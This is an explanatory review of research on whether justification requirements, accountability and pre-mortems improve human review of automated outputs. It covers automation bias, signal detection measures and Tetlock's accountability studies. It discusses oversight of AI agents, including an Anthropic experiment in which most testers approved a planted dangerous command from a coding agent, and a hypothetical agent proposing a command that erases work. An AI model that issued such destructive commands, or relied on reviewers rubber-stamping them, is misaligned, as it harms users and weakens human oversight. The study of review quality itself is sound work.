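# Effects of justification and pre-mortem requirements on human review quality

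## What review of automated outputs involves and how its quality is measured

Organisations that use automated systems for consequential work often have a person approve the output. For example, a radiologist checks a suggested reading of a scan, a caseworker signs off a risk score, or a programmer approves a coding agent's commands. These reviewers are meant to catch mistakes, but experiments since the 1990s have found that they miss a large share of them, often when the evidence of the mistake is clearly visible.

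Justification requirements and pre-mortems are two remedies that need no new technology. A justification requirement makes reviewers record reasons for their decisions. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan or decision has already failed and list the possible causes. Either might make reviewers better at catching mistakes, or might only make their reviews slower, more cautious and better documented. Telling these results apart requires a careful definition of "better" review.

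### From output to effect

Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that uses a language model to write software and run commands on the programmer's machine. Midway through a task, the agent proposes a command that would reset the project to its last saved version and erase any work done since. When prompted, the programmer can accept the command, which then runs immediately, reject it, or correct it by telling the agent to save the recent work first. Nobody else reviews the decision before it takes effect.

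The programmer in this example is the reviewer, the person who must accept, reject or correct an automated system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer can get the information needed to choose well by running one command that lists the unsaved changes. But checking takes time, most commands like the one under review are harmless, and there may be dozens more to review before lunch.

Rubber-stamping means accepting outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection, even if accepting them was the right decision. For example, a programmer who accepts a command to discard changes by reflex has rubber-stamped it. The record would be identical if the programmer had first reviewed the list of changes and found nothing worth keeping. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, contrasts a symbolic gesture with oversight by someone in a position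 to monitor the system in substance. It keeps the word "effective" for involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is harder to meet because a reviewer can examine every output carefully and still miss the bad ones.

Approval rates hint at how common rubber-stamping is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are clearly capable of pushing back. Some of the gap must come from what they are reviewing, since most commands are safe and users can dislike a plan for many reasons.

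Anthropic tested how people respond to unsafe commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own projects at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, few experiments are this similar to reviewing automated outputs in practice, because it used a live agent, a yes-or-no prompt and a wrong output that anyone who read it could have recognised.

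### Automation bias

Much rubber-stamping results from automation bias, the tendency to use an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. The term comes from aviation research. Skitka's laboratory study in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, is one of the clearest demonstrations of the bias.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. The flights included 100 events that required a response. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to press. They knew from their instructions that the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

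The aid stayed silent on six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without one, who had to watch the gauges, missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka calls it an omission error when people miss an event because the aid was silent, and a commission error when they follow a wrong directive. Commission errors are the closer match to review, because a reviewer always has an output to judge, although an output can also mislead by leaving something out.

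In the same study, students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many events where it was right. A remedy that made people ignore the aid altogether would have lost that gain. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. Following bad directives was instead correlated with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, at 0.66.

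Skitka's second study tested ways to get people to check automated directives, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Showing the word "Verify" beside every directive made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Students whose training stressed that they must verify directives followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones, against 3.84 after ordinary training, a difference too small to rule out chance. Only training that described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number, to 2.59, and it did not reduce omissions. Justification requirements appeal in large part because reviewers can ignore a reminder but can't skip a box that blocks the "accept" button until they type a reason.

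The pattern found in students' button-pressing also appears in doctors' professional judgements. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

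In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

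Those averages probably understate the damage per error, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the sound cases, the raw gap on the flawed ones was about 23 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. But the trial had no group working without AI, so its results don't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The physicians were also writing their own diagnoses with a model's answer beside them, which is a somewhat different task from judging that answer.

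A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 physicians on the same kind of task with a newer model. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. But the traffic light gave physicians new information about which cases to distrust. A requirement to write down reasons adds no such information, so it can only help by getting reviewers to make better use of what they already have.

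### Missed errors, false rejections and what lies beneath them

A reviewer can accept a wrong output, which is a missed error, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. Papers also call a missed error overreliance, undercorrection or, as above, a commission error, and they call a false rejection underreliance or overcorrection.

Much research on AI advice has not objectively measured whether people rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies, partly because they required such measures. Trust questionnaires measure attitudes, which may not match behaviour. Agreement rates measure behaviour but don't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their findings may not apply to professional reviewers.

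Counting both kinds of mistake is a start, but the counts depend on both a reviewer's discrimination and their rejection threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The rejection threshold is how likely an error must seem before the reviewer rejects an output. Signal detection theory, the mathematics psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

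The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, as two bell curves might. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and rejects whatever falls beyond it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. In the words of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study whose overseers are language models, it is "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer". The threshold, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

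d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With H and F defined this way, a positive c means reluctance to reject and a negative c means eagerness.

Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and two reviewers who each go through all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | 6 | 8 |
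| Correct outputs rejected, of 90 | 5 | 25 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 91 | 73 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| Threshold, c | 0.67 | −0.13 |

For A, H is 0.60 and F is 5/90, or 0.056. Their z values are 0.253 and −1.593, and subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 1.85. For B, H is 0.80 and F is 25/90, or 0.278. Their z values are 0.842 and −0.589, which give a d′ of about 1.43.

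B catches more errors than A because B rejects more outputs overall, but B is worse at telling incorrect outputs from correct ones. Under the model, if A rejected enough outputs to catch eight errors, as B does, A would also reject about 14 correct outputs, compared with B's 25. If B rejected only five correct outputs, as A does, B would catch about four errors.

Accuracy alone does not show this. Worse, a reviewer who accepts every output unread will have high accuracy wherever errors are rare. Here, that reviewer would be right on 90 of the 100 outputs, one fewer than A and 17 more than B.

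B's 20 extra false rejections come with two extra catches, so B is the better reviewer if a missed error is more than ten times as harmful as a false rejection, as it may be when the outputs are commands that can delete a database. The right threshold depends on the same ratio. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the reviewer should reject whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in eleven. Whatever the ratio, a reviewer with better discrimination (a higher d′) catches more errors at any given rate of false rejections. A remedy that raises d′ is therefore an improvement almost anywhere, while one that only moves the threshold may help in one workplace and do harm in another.

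A study has to record both rates to know which of these it has found. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch favors suspicious reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals of the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a session, but Anthropic gives no matching figures for safe commands. The testers may have stopped reading, or they may have kept reading but become more willing to approve commands. If they refused safe commands at the 3% rate of ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8, well below B's, but this is a guess because that rate comes from a different group of people.

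Small counts also make d′ unreliable. A reviewer who catches every error, or none, has a rate of 1 or 0, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this correction along with pooling several tests. Pooling is important because the correction alone gives the person who accepted all 100 outputs unread a d′ of about 0.85, so a d′ based on only ten errors deserves little weight.

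### How thresholds move unseen

Benk and Miller ran an experiment that shows why the distinction is worth the bother. In the study by Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone and some had a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Others got tools for exploring the evidence with no recommendation at all. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did d′. The threshold did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People with the exploration tools kept roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. An evaluation that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the interface made no difference.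 (The threshold here is for saying "present", not for rejecting the machine's answer, so the result bears on review by analogy.)

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore rejected 66% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43 for discriminating between the two. Discrimination over a whole workload is presumably better, because disagreements are the hard cases.

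These people also erred in the opposite direction from Anthropic's testers, most often by rejecting good advice. They had a judgement of their own to defend, which someone clicking through permission prompts usually has not formed. The problem is therefore broader than people trusting machines too much. People in both settings are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones, and whether they accept or reject too many depends on how the task is set up.

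### What a demand for reasons can vary

"Make them write down why" covers many different rules, and there are grounds to expect different effects from them.

A reviewer can write reasons before seeing the machine's output, after seeing it but before deciding, or after deciding. Reasons written after the decision cannot improve it, unless the reviewer looked harder because they expected to write them. They may still be useful later as a record.

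A one-sided requirement is a justification requirement that applies to only one of the two decisions, accepting or rejecting. It makes that decision more work, so people will probably make it less often. Suppose B's employer requires a written paragraph for every rejection, and B cuts false rejections from 25 to five without getting better at telling good work from bad. B's accuracy rises from 73% to about 89%, but missed errors also rise, from two to between five and six. By the same reasoning, requiring a justification for every acceptance would probably lead B to catch more errors but also reject more good work.

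Requirements also differ in which side they make the reviewer argue. Reviewers who must defend the decision they favour will search for support, and they may find it whether or not the decision is sound. A rule can instead make them argue against the output by listing ways it could be wrong. A pre-mortem goes further by having them assume the output was wrong and explain how. Any of these requirements might reveal a real flaw, but they might equally produce plausible worries about a good output. In that case, reviewers become more suspicious of good and bad outputs alike, and d′ does not change.

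The last choice is who, if anyone, reads the reviewer's reasons. It may be a supervisor who samples a few or an investigator after an accident. Having a reader creates accountability, the expectation that one may have to explain a decision to someone else. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility followed its bad directives most often. Having a reader also gives the reviewer a motive to write what that reader would like to see.

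All of these rules take time, and how much depends more on the volume of work than on the rule. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. At one minute of writing per prompt, 200 prompts would take more than three hours, and few people would still be writing anything thoughtful by the end.

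## How expecting to be questioned changes a decision

A caseworker who signs off risk scores will probably decide differently if a supervisor may later ask why, but it is less certain that the decisions will be better. Most of what psychologists know about this effect goes back to work that Philip Tetlock began in the early 1980s, in which people judged strangers, essays and public policies without advice from a machine. Experiments with automated aids came later and are far fewer, so claims about reviewers rely heavily on inference from similar tasks.

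*Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) lists four components of accountability, taken from an earlier review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock: someone is watching, others can trace the act to the person, the person expects to give reasons, and consequences depend on how somebody assesses the performance. A text box for reasons supplies only the third. Putting the reviewer's name in the log makes the decision traceable, and a supervisor who samples the log and brings it up in appraisals adds the consequences.

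### Conforming, anticipating objections and defending

Tetlock's theory assumes that people would rather not think harder than they need to. When they expect to answer for a judgement, they look for an easy way to avoid looking foolish. Which way is easy depends on what they know about the questioner and whether they have already committed themselves.

If the caseworker knows that the supervisor trusts the scores, the easiest course is to trust them too instead of weighing the case. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. If the caseworker doesn't know what the supervisor thinks, a safe decision has to be defensible against questions from any direction, so the caseworker needs to think of those questions first. This is pre-emptive self-criticism, which is presumably what people want when they add a reasons box to a review screen.

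Once the caseworker has signed, reversing the decision looks careless or weak, so they look for reasons why it was right and any critic would be wrong. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering. People can mix these responses. For example, someone who is unsure of the supervisor's view may guess at it, lean that way, and still prepare for objections.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all of this in one experiment. (Skitka later ran the flight-simulator studies.) They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some were promised complete anonymity. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whose views were either unknown, consistently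 liberal or consistently conservative. Four groups wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions, and the other four wrote them down afterwards. Those expecting a conversation were told about it before either step, so the two orders differed only in whether people had already committed to a position when they wrote.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how far the person relates them. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1, while being torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scores 3. Nobody reached the top score of 7. Attitude scores also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers indicating more liberal attitudes.

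| Expected questioner | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, took a stand first | Attitude, wrote first | Attitude, took a stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who expected to be questioned by a stranger and wrote down their thoughts before marking their position produced the most complex thoughts. Those who expected the same stranger but marked their position first scored 1.39 for complexity, lower than anonymous people who also marked theirs first. Commitment alone made little difference, since anonymous people scored about the same in either order. Thinking narrowed only when people had committed to a position and also expected to be questioned. A reviewer who clicks "accept" and then sees a box asking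 for reasons is in roughly the same situation.

People who expected a liberal partner also reported more liberal views than the anonymous group, and people who expected a conservative partner reported more conservative views. This happened only among those who wrote down their thoughts before reporting their views, which surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be nearly automatic. The shift shrank but did not disappear when they controlled for the thoughts people had listed. People seem to have used the writing time to persuade themselves. Asking for reasons before the decision may therefore not always be best, because reviewers who know what the boss wants may use the justification box to persuade themselves it is right.

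None of this shows better judgement, because there is no correct answer about the nuclear freeze against which Tetlock and colleagues could measure accuracy or discrimination. Even the best group's average was well below the score for recognising two sides of an issue. A reviewer who thinks of more considerations for and against every output may be no better at telling the wrong ones from the right ones. Accountable people were also more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), although they reported having more fun.

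### When accountability helps and when it backfires

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps, he said, is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must expect to answer to someone they respect, must not know what that person thinks, and must not be under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

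Gill and colleagues add that accountability can backfire when people see it as illegitimate. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that the audience also has to care about accuracy, because people give the kind of explanation their audience rewards.

According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability has reduced bias only where people learned of it before the task, and where the bias came from a failure to use all the relevant cues or to attend to their own thinking. Accountability gets people to try harder with the information they have. In Tetlock's early experiments, accountable people paid more attention to available evidence that contradicted a first impression, and they were less overconfident when they predicted how others would behave. The students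 in Skitka's flight simulator could also have made more use of the evidence, since accurate gauges were on the same screen as the wrong directive. Questioning won't much help a caseworker who sees a risk score and none of the data behind it.

Trying harder can also make decisions worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for the American intelligence agencies, cites experiments in which accountable people were distracted by nearly irrelevant information, fell for plausible but false reasoning, or became more attached to sunk costs. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen offer a likely reason for the distraction. People who must account for their process use more information, which may help only when the task requires weighing all of it. A case file contains much that has no bearing on whether the score is right, and a caseworker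 anxious to look thorough may use it anyway.

In an experiment by Fox and Staw, described by Tetlock and colleagues, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A reviewer who has approved a system's outputs for a year has a similar sunk cost.

Expecting to be questioned can even increase bias because people expect the audience to share it, or at least to find it defensible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, a paper on screening job applicants, cites two studies by Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter in which raters who had to account for their evaluations showed more age bias than raters who did not. But in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a study of how people judge moral character, neither process nor outcome accountability made a significant difference.

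### A manager who favours the machine

Suppose the caseworker's manager chose the risk-scoring system, praises it in meetings, and circulates a monthly list of the people who override it most. The manager also reads the written reason that the caseworker must give for every decision.

The caseworker may well respect the manager, but already knows the manager's views. Agreeing with the machine is the easy answer, and having to write a justification may only help the caseworker believe it. Professionals are also susceptible to this. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which the participants were staff from real advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. This was still a simulation, and about advertising, but it is closer to office work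 than students debating nuclear weapons.

The list also arrives too late. By the end of the month, the decisions on it are long past, so the people named will defend their overrides. Everyone else has many acceptances to defend, and evidence that the scores are unreliable calls all of those into question.

The manager also doesn't seem to want accuracy. The list counts sound and mistaken rejections alike, and there is no list of people who accepted a wrong score. Caseworkers who notice this may decide that the questions exist to protect the purchase of the scoring tool. Gill and colleagues describe people reacting against rules they regard as illegitimate, though it's hard to guess how caseworkers would react. Some might override out of irritation, but more would probably paste the same sentence into every box.

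The remaining condition is about unused cues. The manager's enthusiasm gives the caseworker less reason to open the file, but any evidence of the error in it is still there to find.

Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection to argue that accountability can change only the mix of errors unless it also changes what analysts know or how they process it. The reviewer who rejected six of ten wrong outputs and five of 90 correct ones had a d′ of 1.85 and a threshold of 0.67. Suppose the manager's preference raises the threshold to 1.2 without changing d′. The reviewer will now catch about four wrong outputs and reject one or two correct ones. Right decisions rise from 91 to about 92 in 100, so a manager who looks only at accuracy will conclude that the questioning is working, even though missed errors rise from four to six.

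A manager who distrusted the machine would shift the threshold in the opposite direction. On Tetlock's account, a better questioner would be someone outside the line of command who doesn't reveal an opinion of the machine and asks about a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. Reviewers would have to know about the sampling before they start.

It is hard for an organisation to keep reviewers from learning what their questioner considers a good procedure. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that experimenters deliberately withhold this information, whereas organisations have norms that newcomers learn. After a few months, reviewers will know which phrases satisfy the auditor. Patil and colleagues also suspect that small changes in how the request is worded matter. Asking reviewers to help the questioner understand how they see a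 case is friendlier than ordering them to defend the decision, and people tend to respond badly when they feel that their employer thinks them lazy or incompetent.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An auditor can ask how the reviewer checked an output (process accountability) or whether the decision proved right (outcome accountability). Laboratory psychologists have mostly favored process accountability. In the studies that Patil and colleagues review, people under process accountability gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly and were less attached to sunk costs than people under outcome accountability. The usual explanation is that demanding results adds stress without showing people how to achieve them, while people who answer for their method are safe as long as they can defend it.

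Even laboratory studies have found exceptions. De Langhe and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required more holistic judgement. In another experiment, people held accountable for their accuracy were less willing to follow a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. A reviewer who did the same with a machine that is nearly always right could reject many correct outputs.

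Patil and colleagues also distrust the comparison between process and outcome groups. The process groups typically expected a respectful interview about their thinking, while many outcome groups got only a bonus scheme, so the difference could come from how the experimenters treated people. Chang and colleagues, whose team also included Tetlock, add that almost all these experiments lasted a single session, which left participants little chance to learn from results.

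Their own experiment ran for ten months as part of a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the American intelligence services sponsored in 2014 and 2015. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Participants could give probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Everyone had the same 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice. Outcome forecasters were then accountable only for accuracy, and process forecasters for the quality of their methods. Half of the process score came from activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing links, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. Hybrid forecasters were accountable for accuracy and process in equal parts.

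Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in these two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead later in the season, which a single-session experiment would not have shown.

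A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for outcome-accountable forecasters recruited in the same way. This difference is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker because, as Chang and colleagues warn, they did not assign people to this group at random, and its members had neither training nor feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the gap. The lack of training probably doesn't, because untrained forecasters under outcome accountability did as well as trained ones.

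The process group, whose members answered for their method, made the least accurate forecasts of the three groups but wrote the most persuasive reasons. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading them, against 9.9% for the hybrid group's reasons and 8.2% for the outcome group's. About 85% of those changes were improvements, and the average gain was similar whichever group had written the reasons. An employer who grades reviewers on their written reasons could therefore misjudge how accurate the reviewers' own judgments are.

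Outcome accountability is not simple to apply to review, because it depends on knowing the outcomes. The forecasters saw a question settled about three times a month, but reviewers may never learn whether they were right. A rejected output doesn't take effect, so nobody sees what it would have done, and an accepted error can stay hidden for years. Where errors are rare, scoring reviewers on accuracy alone would also reward those who accept everything.

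People game outcome measures too. Tetlock and Mellers recall division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who got a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. To ensure an increase, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which harmed the company as a whole. With process measures, the problem is that checking turns into a ritual for the benefit of the checker.

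An employer could give reviewers feedback similar to the forecasters' by planting known errors among the outputs, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and scoring false rejections as well as missed errors. Some version of the hybrid would then be worth trying, because individual hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group and gave reasons nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

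### Accountability with an automated aid

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students working with an automated aid showed less automation bias if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions than if they were not. This is among the accountability experiments closest to reviewing, because the participants had an aid that could be wrong and other information that could expose its errors. Both kinds of accountability are closer to outcome than to process accountability, so the result is more consistent with the forecasting tournament than with the older laboratory results. However, one would need to know how often the accountable students ignored correct directives to tell whether they checked better or only became warier of the aid.

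*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier series of studies by the same research group, drew on two populations. Its abstract reports results for subjects who perceived themselves as accountable, which is not the same as being made accountable by the experimenters.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then analysed the pilots' self-reports and found that those who felt accountable for their performance had checked the automation more.

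Demanding accountability from pilots, which the experimenters controlled, made no detectable difference. Pilots who described themselves as accountable did check their instruments more, but the experimenters did not decide which pilots would feel that way, so this result can't establish that feeling accountable makes pilots check more. Being careful may lead a pilot both to feel responsible and to check the instruments. If the question came after the flight, pilots may also have described themselves as accountable because they had just spent the flight cross-checking everything. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had failed. At that point there are usually several other comparisons to try, and one of them may look convincing by chance.

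Skitka's earlier finding about students needs the same caution. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility followed more of its wrong directives, but they reported this feeling at the end of the session. After following the aid for an hour, they may have based their answers on what they had noticed themselves doing.

Rewarding people for a practice that correlates with accuracy may not make them more accurate. In the forecasting tournament, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate in all three groups, but the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. An employer who finds that good reviewers open more source documents, and so starts scoring everyone on how many they open, could be disappointed in the same way.

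Accountability helped students but had no clear effect on pilots, though the pilots' result may have been too imprecise to show one. Another possible explanation is that students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake, so expecting questions changes their situation a lot, whereas pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers. If so, a new requirement to give reasons would help casual workers who click through a queue more than it would help radiologists. An experiment could test this guess by giving both groups the same task.

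Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites Shah and Bliss (2017) and the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can raise performance. Wilkins also notes that most of the research is about people dealing with other people rather than working with machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, along with task and interface, among the factors that appear to affect how large and persistent automation bias is.

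Skitka's second study, with students who worked alone or in pairs, helps show what accountability adds to a plain instruction. When people see the word "Verify" beside a directive, they know what to do, but nobody will ask whether they did it. Students given the stricter training were told that they must verify, again with no one to answer to. Their error counts varied more from person to person than those of students given ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 2.12 against 1.61. Perhaps some students took the rule seriously and others ignored it, which would be easy to miss in an average.

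Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, even though a second crew member might have acted as the watching presence in Lerner and Tetlock's list. Skitka had anticipated this possibility from research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A second reviewer may therefore dilute responsibility instead of adding scrutiny. But Skitka's co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the study is weaker evidence about colleagues who can give the task their full attention.

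Only training about the errors themselves reduced commission errors. That training included the same instruction to verify everything, so students seem to have benefited from also knowing what to look for.

A more recent experiment on AI advice supports the same conclusion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, some participants learned beforehand what percentage of the AI system's recommendations were wrong, others learned what percentage were correct, and a control group learned neither. Participants who were warned about errors adopted less of the AI's bias. Such a warning gives reviewers new information, as the traffic-light ratings did in the physicians' trial.

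Researchers have begun to apply Tetlock's theory to generative AI. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that a teacher who uses a model's recommendation may feel less answerable for it when the policy doesn't specify who checks the output. It proposes making expectations about review explicit before the teacher decides, so that the teacher has a reason to consider alternatives. Considering alternatives for this reason is again pre-emptive self-criticism, in a setting much closer to the review of AI outputs than the policy debates of 1989. But testing the proposal by asking teachers how accountable they feel will run into the problem that Mosier and colleagues had with the pilots.

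## What writing down reasons does to a judgement

In most experiments on accountability, people who gave reasons also expected someone to hear them. But many organisations ask reviewers for written reasons that nobody is likely to read unless something goes wrong. Writing them might still change the decision, because putting reasons into words affects what the writer thinks about. The experiments suggest that it can, but the effect depends heavily on whether people write reasons for their judgement or against it.

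### Reasons for and reasons against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, examined why people are so often too sure of their answers. In earlier quizzes, people who said they were certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. The psychologists suspected that people who lean towards an answer look mainly for evidence in its favour.

In their second experiment, 200 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first half of the quiz, they chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. In the second half, they also wrote down reasons before giving the probability. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

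Koriat and colleagues measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely to be correct. Writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration significantly, but writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people come up with supporting reasons anyway. This suggests that an ordinary reasons box won't improve calibration, since a reviewer who decides and then writes why is doing much the same as the group that didn't improve.

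Writing one reason for an answer and one against it did not reliably help either, which surprised the researchers. The reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. Another 44 volunteers wrote one reason supporting each answer before choosing, and they did no better. A balanced list helped in the first experiment, where 73 volunteers had to write every reason they could find for and against both answers. That took about three minutes a question, which is too slow for a long queue of permission prompts.

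People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the opposing group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with those 11 included.

Overconfident people can improve their calibration just by lowering every probability, without getting better at discriminating between right and wrong answers. The share of correct answers rose only slightly in the opposing group. In the first experiment, volunteers also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (correlation 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing counter-reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.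 For a reviewer, this would be closer to a shift in the rejection threshold than to a gain in d′.

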